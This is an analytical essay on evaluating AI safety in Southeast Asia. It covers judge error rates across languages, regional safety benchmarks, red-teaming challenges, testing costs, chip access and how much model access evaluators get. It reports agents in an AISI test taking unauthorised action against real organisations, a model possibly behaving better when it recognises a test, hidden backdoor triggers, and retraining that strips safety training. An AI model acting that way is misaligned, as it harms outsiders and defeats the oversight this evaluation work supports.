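SEA-SafeguardBench can be used to compare the errors one model makes when judging replies in English and Burmese. Its general set contains 600 English replies and their human-checked translations, so the same 251 replies are harmful in every language. Tasawong and colleagues asked several models to pick out the harmful replies. Their published error rates for Llama 3.1-8B imply roughly the following counts.

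| | English | Burmese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies in the set | 251 of 600 | 251 of 600 |
| Harmful replies that the judge caught | 198 | 42 |
| Safe replies that the judge wrongly flagged | 70 | 12 |
| Total flagged | 268 | 54 |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 45% | 9% |
| True failure rate | 42% | 42% |

The judge made these replies look five times safer in Burmese than in English, though they were equally dangerous in both languages. Its English figure is close to the correct one partly by chance, because it missed 53 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 70 safe ones, and these errors nearly cancel out.

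A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For Burmese, this is (9% − 3.4%) / (16.7% − 3.4%), which gives the true 42%. In practice, the tester has to estimate the catch rate from a human-labelled sample. With 100 harmful Burmese replies in that sample, the estimate could easily be off by seven points either way, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from about 27% to over 90%. The same sample in English would give a range of roughly 37% to 48%. The correction helps with a fairly good judge but is too imprecise to be useful with one that misses five out of six harmful replies.

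Testers therefore need to check the AI judge separately in each language. Lee and colleagues compared a panel of three AI judges with human graders. The correlation between their scores was 0.95 for prompts fully adapted to Korea, but only 0.75 for plain Korean translations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by national institutes, used the human label when a human and the automated judge disagreed about a refusal.

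### The main regional tests

*SEA-HELM* (2025) is a broad set of language tests from AI Singapore, a national research programme. At release, its safety section tested only whether models could detect toxic text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. A model can be good at recognising an insult and still write one on request, so a high safety score is weak evidence of safe behaviour.

RabakBench tests filters, the programs that screen messages before or after a model handles them. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,341 examples in Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They scored 13 filters using F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching harmful text without false alarms. Amazon's filter scored 66.5 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay and 0.6 in Tamil, where it let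 almost all the harmful text through. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored between 79 and 84 in all four languages. A company that buys the wrong filter may have almost no protection in one of its customers' languages.

The ranking is less certain than it looks from the scores. About a fifth of the examples came from deliberate attacks on five filters, including Amazon's, and the researchers kept the attacks that fooled them, which puts those five at a disadvantage. The correct labels also came from a vote among three AI models. Chua and colleagues had checked the models' labels against those of six people and found agreement (kappa) of 0.68 to 0.72, but on only 50 examples.

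ThaiSafetyBench contains 1,954 malicious Thai prompts. Ukarapol and colleagues tested 24 models on it and found that closed models were generally safer than open ones, and that further training on Thai or other regional text did not reliably make models safer. Prompts about Thai matters drew harmful answers more often than general prompts did. The general prompts are translations of an English test that has been public since 2023, so the models' greater exposure to them in training may explain the difference.

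IMDA ran the 2024 challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. For half a day, 54 experts tried to get biased answers out of four models by asking everyday questions. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that participants submitted, and 69.4% of the accepted ones were in regional languages. This share does not measure how often the models fail in those languages, because participants may have tried harder, or written more fluently, in their own languages.

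The second challenge, in January 2026, added Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one app's secret stayed protected through more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, but a simple question in Khmer revealed it at once. This result is a good reason to run a proper Khmer test, but it can't replace one, because the successful prompts differed between the two languages and it reflects one participant's experience with one app.

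| Test | Who designed and ran it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEA-HELM, safety part | AI Singapore | Detecting toxic text in four languages |
| RabakBench | GovTech Singapore and a Singaporean university | Filters in four languages |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | AI Singapore, VISTEC (a Thai research institute) and Google | Filters and models in seven regional languages and English |
| ThaiSafetyBench | Staff of SCBX, a Thai banking group | Models in Thai |
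| 2024 challenge | IMDA and Humane Intelligence, with nine partner institutes | Bias in English and nine other languages |
| 2026 challenge | IMDA, with 14 partner institutes | Data leaks in English and regional languages |

Singapore led all of these except ThaiSafetyBench, and its National Research Foundation paid for SEA-SafeguardBench. The partner institutes in the challenges, such as Hanoi University of Science and Technology and Indonesia's BRIN, helped choose experts and define the biases, but IMDA controlled the overall framework. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the partners' role was closer to thin design authority than to full design authority. The work still gave people in Hanoi and Jakarta practice they could use in a test of their own.

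Several of the testers also make models. AI Singapore develops the SEA-LION models and scores them on its own benchmarks. An SCBX company makes the Thai model Typhoon, and about 19% of the prompts in ThaiSafetyBench come from material that the company had used in Typhoon 2's safety training. Typhoon 2's results on those prompts are therefore weak evidence of its safety. Ukarapol and colleagues disclose where the prompts came from, so an outside team could remove them and score the models again.

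A tester can also depend too much on the state. Ukarapol and colleagues left the 65 prompts about the monarchy out of the public version to comply with Thai regulations, so outsiders cannot check that part of the result. Government rules can therefore limit independent publication even when no developer is involved.

### What regional testers can do better than others

Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, argue that foreign testing institutes should draw on the region's languages and its knowledge of local threats, such as the gangs that run scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. They add that criminals in any country can exploit a weakness in one language by translating their requests into it. A laboratory in London would therefore benefit if a Cambodian team found such a weakness in Khmer.

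Local testers' advantage comes more from local knowledge than from language skills. A large developer can hire Burmese speakers, and leading developers have already closed most of the gap on translated tests. They would find it harder to learn what a convincing fake call from the Thai police sounds like this year, or which rumour could start a riot in a particular town. Thai banks and police have records of real scams. A Thai team could turn these records into 300 requests and count how many a model helps with, a test that few teams abroad could write.

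Local-language tests can cover only some of the gravest dangers from AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that escapes human control. A set of Thai scam requests would reveal little about any of these, but other tests include some of them. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 389 of the 1,235 tasks concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and the instructions for SEA-SafeguardBench include hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

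Safety tests in local languages mostly measure what a model will say. If a model refused every Burmese request about pathogens, the tester still would not know how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. Finding out requires biologists, a secure laboratory and perhaps a version of the model without its safeguards. Language hardly matters for some autonomy risks, because an agent that copies itself to another server does so in code. A country with excellent language tests would still have to rely on others for evidence about these capabilities, or build a second, more expensive kind of team.

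The AI safety institute of South Korea, a high-income country, built the ROK-FORTRESS benchmark with Scale AI, an American company. Korean policy experts decided how much weight to give each kind of harm. Malaysia or Thailand could ask for their own experts to set the weights in a joint test, even if the partner supplied most of the engineers.

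## What an evaluation costs and what computing power the region can use

A test built from Thai scam records would need native speakers, engineers and some computing power. Computing is usually the cheapest of these when the test is of a chatbot. It becomes expensive when a team tests AI agents on long tasks, or runs and retrains very large models itself. Malaysia alone has approved enough data centres to supply such a team many times over, but other customers use most of their chips.

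### The bill for a language test

Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English. A team can estimate the cost of a test with this formula:

cost = tasks × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + scoring + human labelling + staff

The token counts are averages for one attempt at one task. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses the part in brackets to calculate what an AI system spends on each task.

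A team that writes 500 questions in Indonesian, adapts them into Malay, Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese, and sends every version five times will collect 12,500 replies. If a question averages 400 tokens, including the chatbot's instructions, and a reply averages 800, the model processes 5 million tokens and generates 10 million. The table shows the fee for four models, using the prices in *TraceBench* (2026), which dates from August. Newer models may cost more.

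| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fee for 12,500 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $13.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $25 | $275 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $325 |

Models that reason before they answer can cost several times more, because developers bill the reasoning as output. If GPT-5.5 wrote 4,000 tokens per reply instead of 800, the fee would be $1,525. Burmese also costs more than English, because models usually split its script into more tokens. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of low-resource languages pay more for each unit of useful output, and that exchange rates add risk because providers charge in US dollars.

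People cost far more than the model. The estimate below assumes that writers and annotators earn $18 an hour, the rate Tasawong and colleagues paid their students. It also assumes that technical staff earn $57,000 a year, three times the average pay in Malaysia's data-protection budget.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing 500 questions | 20 minutes each | $3,000 |
| Adapting them into four languages | 10 minutes per version | $6,000 |
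| Model fees | GPT-5.5, as above | $325 |
| AI judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,500 tokens in and 200 out per reply | $68 |
| Human check of the judge | Two people, 300 replies per language, 3 minutes each | $2,700 |
| Technical staff | Two people for two months | $19,000 |
| Total | | about $31,100 |

The model and the judge together account for just over 1% of the total cost. The share would be smaller in a medical test, because doctors charge more than students. When the developer releases a new version, the team can reuse its questions and would pay about $5,300: about $390 in fees, $2,700 for human checks and perhaps $2,200 for two weeks of an engineer's time.

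A real project's costs also include failed runs. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, cost $11,364 to develop. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that an AI auditor can check a 500-task benchmark for only $200 to $400. If the questions were in Burmese, a Burmese speaker would still have to check whether the auditor had understood them.

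### How many questions are enough

A test uses a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its result depends partly on luck. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) / number of questions)

With 500 independent questions and a measured failure rate of 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45.6% to 54.4%. At a measured failure rate of 10%, the margin is 2.6 points.

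To halve the margin of error, the team needs four times as many questions. Going from 500 to 2,000 would raise the GPT-5.5 fee from $325 to $1,300, which most institutes could afford. But writing and adapting the questions would cost $36,000 instead of $9,000. A team with little money therefore has good reason to choose fewer languages and test each one properly.

Sending the same question five times is a poor substitute for writing more questions, because the replies tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation between 0 and 1:

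effective questions = questions × repeats / (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

If replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, sending 500 questions five times each gives about as much information as 735 independent questions, and the margin of error at a 50% failure rate shrinks only from 4.4 to 3.6 percentage points. If the model always gives the same reply, the repeats add nothing. When replies vary, repeats are still useful for finding a chatbot that gives the right dengue advice only four times out of five.

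The formula covers only the random error from sampling the questions. A judge that misses most harmful Burmese replies will still miss them in a test of 50,000 questions.

### The bill for testing an agent

An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, running a command and using the result to choose what to do next. At each step the model usually processes everything that has happened so far, so a task with many steps costs much more than the same number of separate questions.

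For example, a test might have 100 tasks, each attempted five times, for a total of 500 runs. Each run starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and lasts 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. The model rereads all the earlier text at every step, so its input grows from 5,000 tokens at the first step to 103,000 at the last, and totals 2.7 million over the run. With GPT-5.5, each run costs $14.25 and the whole test costs $7,125.

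Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. GPT-5.5's price for this "cached" input is $0.50 per million tokens instead of $5. If the discount applies to all the repeated text, the cost falls to $2.56 per run, or about $1,280 for the test. A badly written test program that breaks the cache could therefore make the test more than five times as expensive.

Doubling the run to 100 steps would nearly quadruple the input, to 10.4 million tokens. *Proof of Time* found that, in practice, raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

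Reading the logs can cost more than producing them. If an engineer paid $30 an hour spends half an hour on each of the 500 runs, the review costs $7,500. Evaluators who skipped the logs would save money but could miss faults like the one in the Australian gym booking.

Testers can control their spending by capping the cost of each run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for cyberattack and defence, measured how often the agents succeeded under different budget caps. A low cap can make a dangerous agent look harmless because the money runs out before the agent finishes. A regulator reading that an agent failed to break into a test server should ask how much the testers let it spend.

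Running fewer tasks also saves money, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studies this approach on eight benchmarks. But agent tests are often small already. One of the eight, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 tasks, so its margin of error at a 50% success rate is about 10 percentage points if the tasks are treated as a random sample. That may be accurate enough to tell a good agent from a poor one, but not for a regulator to enforce a precise limit on failures.

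### What published tests have cost

Costs vary widely between agent benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared many agents on several benchmarks and skipped one run because it would have cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) collected the costs of running recent models on software tasks. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested whether agents can do AI research.

| Test | Reported cost | Source |
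| --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench | $13 per evaluation on average | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| SWE-bench Verified | Several hundred dollars per pass | *EarlyEval* |
| ResearchGym | Over $300 in fees and about $360 for a rented chip | *ResearchGym* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Over $2,200 per pass for the dearest of three models | *EarlyEval* |
| Online Mind2Web with Claude Opus 4.1 | About $20,000 (estimate; not run) | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |

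These figures leave out the salaries of the people who designed the tests. They will also go out of date quickly because prices change. *AstaBench* (2025) records tokens and converts them to dollars with a fixed price list, so that the costs of earlier and later tests can be compared. It runs on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that logs the tokens automatically. A team in Manila could use Inspect too, without paying for a licence.

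The cost of expert red-teaming is harder to establish, since participants may volunteer or take part on their employers' time, but it can be roughly estimated from the hours worked. IMDA's first challenge took 54 experts half a day, or about 216 hours in total. Their time would be worth about $6,500 at $30 an hour, or about $43,000 at the $200 an hour that a security consultant might charge. Neither figure includes travel, the preparatory workshops or the annotators who read 2,209 answers afterwards.

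### Tests that need very little computing

Teams that run models themselves need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, but they may not need many. Adan and colleagues describe a study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, of how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise two African languages. The study took about 20 GPU-hours on high-end chips, which would cost $100 even at $5 an hour, and a charitable grant paid for the computing. A South African team with no outside funding tested models on African languages using its university's hardware and some rented cloud machines. Its main constraint was its reliance on volunteer annotators.

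A Barcelona team needed only one consumer graphics card to test whether AI models could read fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. Hospitals in those countries supplied the scans, but their staff did not design the test or analyse the results. The hospitals lacked the mix of medical and AI expertise, and the authority to lead the work. Hardware was not the obstacle, as Adan and colleagues point out. A ministry in Vientiane that bought a powerful server before hiring anyone to use it would also lack the expertise to run a test.

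The Ugandan and Barcelona studies used speech and image models, which are usually much smaller than the leading language models. The studies are good evidence that useful testing can be cheap, but they don't help much in estimating the cost of running a frontier-sized model.

### Work that needs more

A team that downloads an open-weight model needs enough chip memory to hold it. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so two can hold the model but leave little room for the text it is processing. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, such a model needs 13 H100s just to load, and in practice running it takes two servers with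 eight chips each.

Renting those 16 chips at $3 per chip-hour, a plausible price, would cost about $1,150 a day. Buying them could cost over half a million dollars. A provider that hosts the model can spread the cost over thousands of customers, which is partly why MiniMax M2.7 could answer all 12,500 questions for $13.50. It makes sense for a team to run the model itself when it wants to alter the model or keep a version that nobody else can change or withdraw.

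Testers can find out what a model can do when it stops refusing by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a few hundred or thousand examples, until it answers requests it used to turn down. This could show whether a model that refuses every Burmese question about pathogens can answer them correctly. The usual method retrains all the parameters and takes about 16 bytes of memory for each, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 H100s. Another method, LoRA, needs less memory because it trains only a small set of added parameters, and it can fit on one or two chips. LoRA is good enough for many tests, but if it fails, retraining all the parameters might still have worked.

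The resulting model has weaker safeguards, so the team also needs secure storage, a short list of people with access and a rule for deleting copies. A university computer room that dozens of students can enter is not secure enough.

### Keeping agents contained

AISI, one of the world's best-funded testing bodies, lost control of a test of AI agents in July 2026. It had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

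AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes three fixes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how staff design tests. Several AISI teams worked on these with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing could resume after about two months.

A similar pause would be very costly for a small institute. Six people each earning $57,000 a year cost $57,000 over two months, more than forty times the $1,280 in fees for the agent test above. This is a good reason to pay for containment first. A basic version would run each agent on a machine that staff wipe after every attempt, replace real websites with copies, and let traffic out only to the company that hosts the model. Someone would watch the runs and be able to stop them. Most of this works on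 ordinary servers because the model itself usually runs on the developer's chips, so the main expense is the security engineer.

Testing without internet access is less realistic. AISI had allowed access because real attackers have it. A new institute could reasonably accept less realism and test a shopping agent in a copy of an online shop, leaving tests of attacks on live networks to better-equipped partners. It could also start from public guidance such as the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*.

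### Whose chips are in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has become the country's main data-centre hub. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) calls the 117 "approved" projects, so some may not be running yet. Investors have put nearly US$100 billion into the industry since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

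Very little of this computing power belongs to anyone who might test AI for the Malaysian public. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the computing power. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report about a site in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. A firm called Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The chips' location in Malaysia gave Malaysian laboratories no right to use them.

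A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. This comes from one anonymous source, and the true share may be quite different. If it is roughly right, operators who lose those clients will need others. Banking executives said in November that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. This might be a good moment for a public institute to ask for cheap computing time, but an operator who sells by the megawatt may consider 16 chips for a week too small an order to be worth arranging.

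The government has more bargaining power than the institute because it approves the projects. It could require operators to set aside some capacity for public-interest research. One ten-thousandth of 23,500 megawatts is 2.35 megawatts, enough to run about 1,500 H100s with their cooling. Operators often don't own the chips in their data centres, so the requirement would have to fall on the chips' owners or take the form of a small levy. Malaysia is already considering a law that would let it monitor data centres' operations and use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Monitoring would show the government who uses the chips but wouldn't give its own testers access to them.

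### The American export rules

Until November 2026, American export controls covered shipping advanced chips but generally not using them remotely. The US government had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import the chips could therefore rent them in Johor.

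The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

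"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The 16 chips needed for a trillion-parameter model are about 2% of that. The remote-access limit is aimed at companies that train or run advanced models on a large scale, not at an evaluator in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta.

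The licence requirement for the chips themselves matters more to evaluators. Its effect depends on how they get their computing.

| How the evaluator gets computing | Likely effect of the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Paying a developer for replies from its model | None |
| Renting chips from an American cloud company | Little; the company can still import chips |
| Renting from a local data centre | More identity checks, and possibly higher prices |
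| Buying advanced chips in one of the five countries | The seller needs a licence |

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Thai university could therefore need a licence to buy used chips from a data centre in Bangkok. The firm also reports that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. These groups have long included Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, so buyers there should check whether they need a licence before ordering.

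*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) cites an industry source who said the exemption would favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google over Thai operators. The source may have an interest in saying so, but the prediction follows from the rule. This advantage would be awkward for independent testing because Google makes leading models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in companies that make them. A Thai institute testing Gemini on Google's own cloud, for example, would depend on Google for both the model and the computing power.

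Southeast Asian governments could use the US government's comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to ask for a simple licence for public testing bodies, limited to perhaps 64 chips. If inspectors could visit the chips, a batch that small would give American officials little reason to worry about diversion to China.

### Research machines and free credits

Some governments in the region already own suitable computers. Thailand's national science agency runs a supercomputer called LANTA with 704 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Sunbird's whole study would occupy it for less than two minutes. Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 H100s. These machines serve many researchers, who typically apply for time and wait in a queue. The wait is acceptable for a yearly benchmark, but less so when a supplier has updated a hospital's chatbot and the ministry wants an answer within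 days. A health ministry could avoid the queue by reserving some hours in advance, at almost no cost. The machines' managers may also refuse to host agents that try to break into other computers.

Cloud companies and AI developers also give researchers free credits. In Adan and colleagues' African cases, the benchmark IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support, and the benchmark AfroBench relied on credits from two providers. Each source required its own application and had its own end date. All 12 projects in the study ran on temporary resources, and none documented a combination of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years.

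For an institute that can pay its staff, credits are not worth accepting for most language tests. In the five-language example, they would save less than $400 out of $31,100, and the team would have to worry about offending the company that supplied them. Credits are more tempting for long agent tests and for a university group with volunteer annotators, where fees may be most of the cash budget. Even in these cases, a ministry could remove the temptation with a grant of a few thousand dollars.

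### Renting or sharing

A team should buy its own chips only if it will use them heavily. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $300,000, lasts four years, uses about $10,500 of electricity a year and takes up half of an engineer's time. The server would cost about $114,000 a year. Renting eight chips at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour, so buying becomes cheaper only after about 4,750 hours of use a year, or 54% of the time. A national team that tests four models a year, with a week of continuous computing for each, would need 672 hours a year, which it could rent for about $16,000.

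Seven such teams would use about 4,700 hours in total, so a machine shared by seven countries would only just break even with renting. If rents doubled, four teams would be enough to break even. If the server became obsolete after two years instead of four, even ten would be too few.

Whatever its price, a shared machine would let countries keep testing if a cloud company closed their accounts, and officials might be more willing to use patient records on a computer they controlled. Adan and colleagues recommend dedicated computing for African institutions partly for similar reasons. But a machine in Kuala Lumpur would still depend on the United States, because replacement chips would require a new American licence. The other six countries would also depend on Malaysia. If a Vietnamese team wanted to test a chatbot that the Malaysian government was promoting, Malaysia would have a reason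 to deny the team access on a pretext such as maintenance.

Governments could get much of the protection more cheaply by renting together. They could sign multi-year contracts with two providers, pay in advance, and bar either from ending the service because of what a test found. At least one provider should have no stake in a major AI developer. Each national team would keep its own copy of the questions, software and logs so it could move to the other provider within days. By Adan and colleagues' standard, this arrangement would come close to giving evaluators control of their infrastructure, since the providers could not withdraw it at will.

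Containment is a better reason to share a facility. Few countries in the region could afford a full-time security engineer to maintain a sealed environment for agents and retrained models, and with only one engineer, no one would watch it during holidays. Seven countries could employ three engineers together if each country paid about $24,000 a year. The facility could start with ordinary servers and rented chips, and buy its own chips only if the queue for evaluations grew long enough to justify them.

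## How an outside evaluator gets access to a model

A shared facility with sealed machines and rented chips would still need models to test. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it, how much of it they see and for how long, so a team with staff, questions and money can still be unable to start.

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with black-box access can only send messages and read replies. This is enough to test whether the hospital chatbot in Java recommends ibuprofen to people with likely dengue, because patients also see only the replies. A single such recommendation proves that the fault exists, but this kind of testing can't rule the fault out, since nobody can send every message a patient might type.

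A developer can also let a tester send messages to a model with its safeguards removed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways: switching off the filters that screen messages, or supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Suppose a public model refused all 300 requests that a Thai team had drawn from scam records. Testing the helpful-only version would show whether a criminal who got past those refusals could use the model to write a convincing script for a fake call from the Thai police. If so, only the safeguards would be protecting the public from that use.

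Access to a model's internals comes in degrees. With "grey-box" access, a tester might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Say a chatbot wrongly continues "For the fever, take" with "ibuprofen" once in every 10,000 replies. A tester who could only read replies would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error once, but one who could see the probabilities would find it with a single query. "White-box" access also covers the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and lets the tester retrain it.

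Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. A tester with black-box access can only look for pandering in its answers, while one with white-box access can check whether the activity inside the model differs between self-described conservative and liberal users. If no program can use that activity to tell the two groups apart, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to their politics. A Malaysian tester could run the same check on users' religion.

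To answer other questions, about the developer's decisions, an evaluator needs access to its records and staff. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula and questioned the people who chose it might have raised the problem years earlier.

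| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it can help answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Replies to chosen messages | Does the chatbot recommend ibuprofen to people with likely dengue? |
| Safeguards removed | Replies without filters or trained refusals | Could the model write a convincing fake police call in Thai? |
| Internals | Probabilities, internal activity, weights, retraining | Does the model keep track of a user's religion when it gives advice? |
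| Records and staff | Training data, internal tests, interviews | How much Khmer did the safety training include? |

### Why replies alone may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's replies have to guess where to look. Guessing can fail badly when the model has a hidden trigger. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it drops its safeguards whenever a message contains three particular words in a particular order. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible triggers, so a team that tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

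A tester with black-box access also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a request for a scam script fails, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the reply, and a company that buys the model without the filter needs to know which. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it produced the answer.

Testers with access to a model's internals have stronger methods. They can calculate which changes to a message would push the model towards a harmful reply, while a black-box tester must rely mostly on trial and error. They can also retrain the model to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Records, such as training data, help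 testers decide where to look. For instance, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The paper has three co-authors who worked for Apollo Research, a company that tests frontier models and would benefit from deeper access. Google, which had the opposite interest, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

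*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for almost any useful audit. The same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who had every training record but couldn't query the model wouldn't know how it behaves. Black-box tests also need less technical skill and still work when the developer changes the model's design, which should appeal to a small institute. But the paper goes too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because newer models can sometimes recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception may have partly reflected its awareness that it was being watched.

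How much access an evaluator needs depends on the decision being made. A health ministry can decide whether a hospital may keep its chatbot after black-box tests of the whole system, as long as the hospital also hands over its instructions and leaflets. The same tests would be weak evidence that a new frontier model cannot help anyone attack a power grid. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar scale, with black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when a model's abilities increase sharply or its release depends on the result.

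### What outcome data can reveal

Once a system is in use, a regulator may learn more from its past decisions than from its weights. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor normally uses historical data to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If a bank in Manila used a tool that approved 60% of men's loan applications and 45% of women's, women's approval rate would be 0.75 times men's. A regulator could calculate this from the bank's records without the developer's help, but would need to do further work to find out whether differences in income explained the gap.

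The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that auditors with comprehensive data were very unlikely to misstate a disparity. Incomplete data made them more likely to underestimate it, and synthetic data tended to hide it. A disparity found in incomplete records therefore deserves attention, but finding none in them is only weak evidence that none exists.

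Auditors can sometimes work without the operator's cooperation. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, carried out what it calls an adversarial audit of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia has used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend.

Outcome data come too late for the first people a system harms, and they exist only if somebody records the outcome. A hospital's website, for example, has no record of whether a patient took ibuprofen. Evaluators also can't use outcome data to detect a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

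### AEF-1 and the question of time

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the property they are studying. It also requires openness about methods, in addition to the conditions on computing, time and control described earlier. A black-box test of the hospital chatbot could meet the standard, but a search for hidden triggers with the same access probably could not.

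The forum's eight founding members include METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, and the think tank RAND, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The European Union's AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, and a ministry in Jakarta or Hanoi can cite that endorsement when it negotiates with a developer. But AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access each question requires, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Adan and colleagues warn that the organisations that drafted such standards mostly had the necessary infrastructure already. The standard also covers only one evaluation at a time, so a team could meet every condition this year and have no access to the model's successor.

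Access in practice falls furthest short on time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests.

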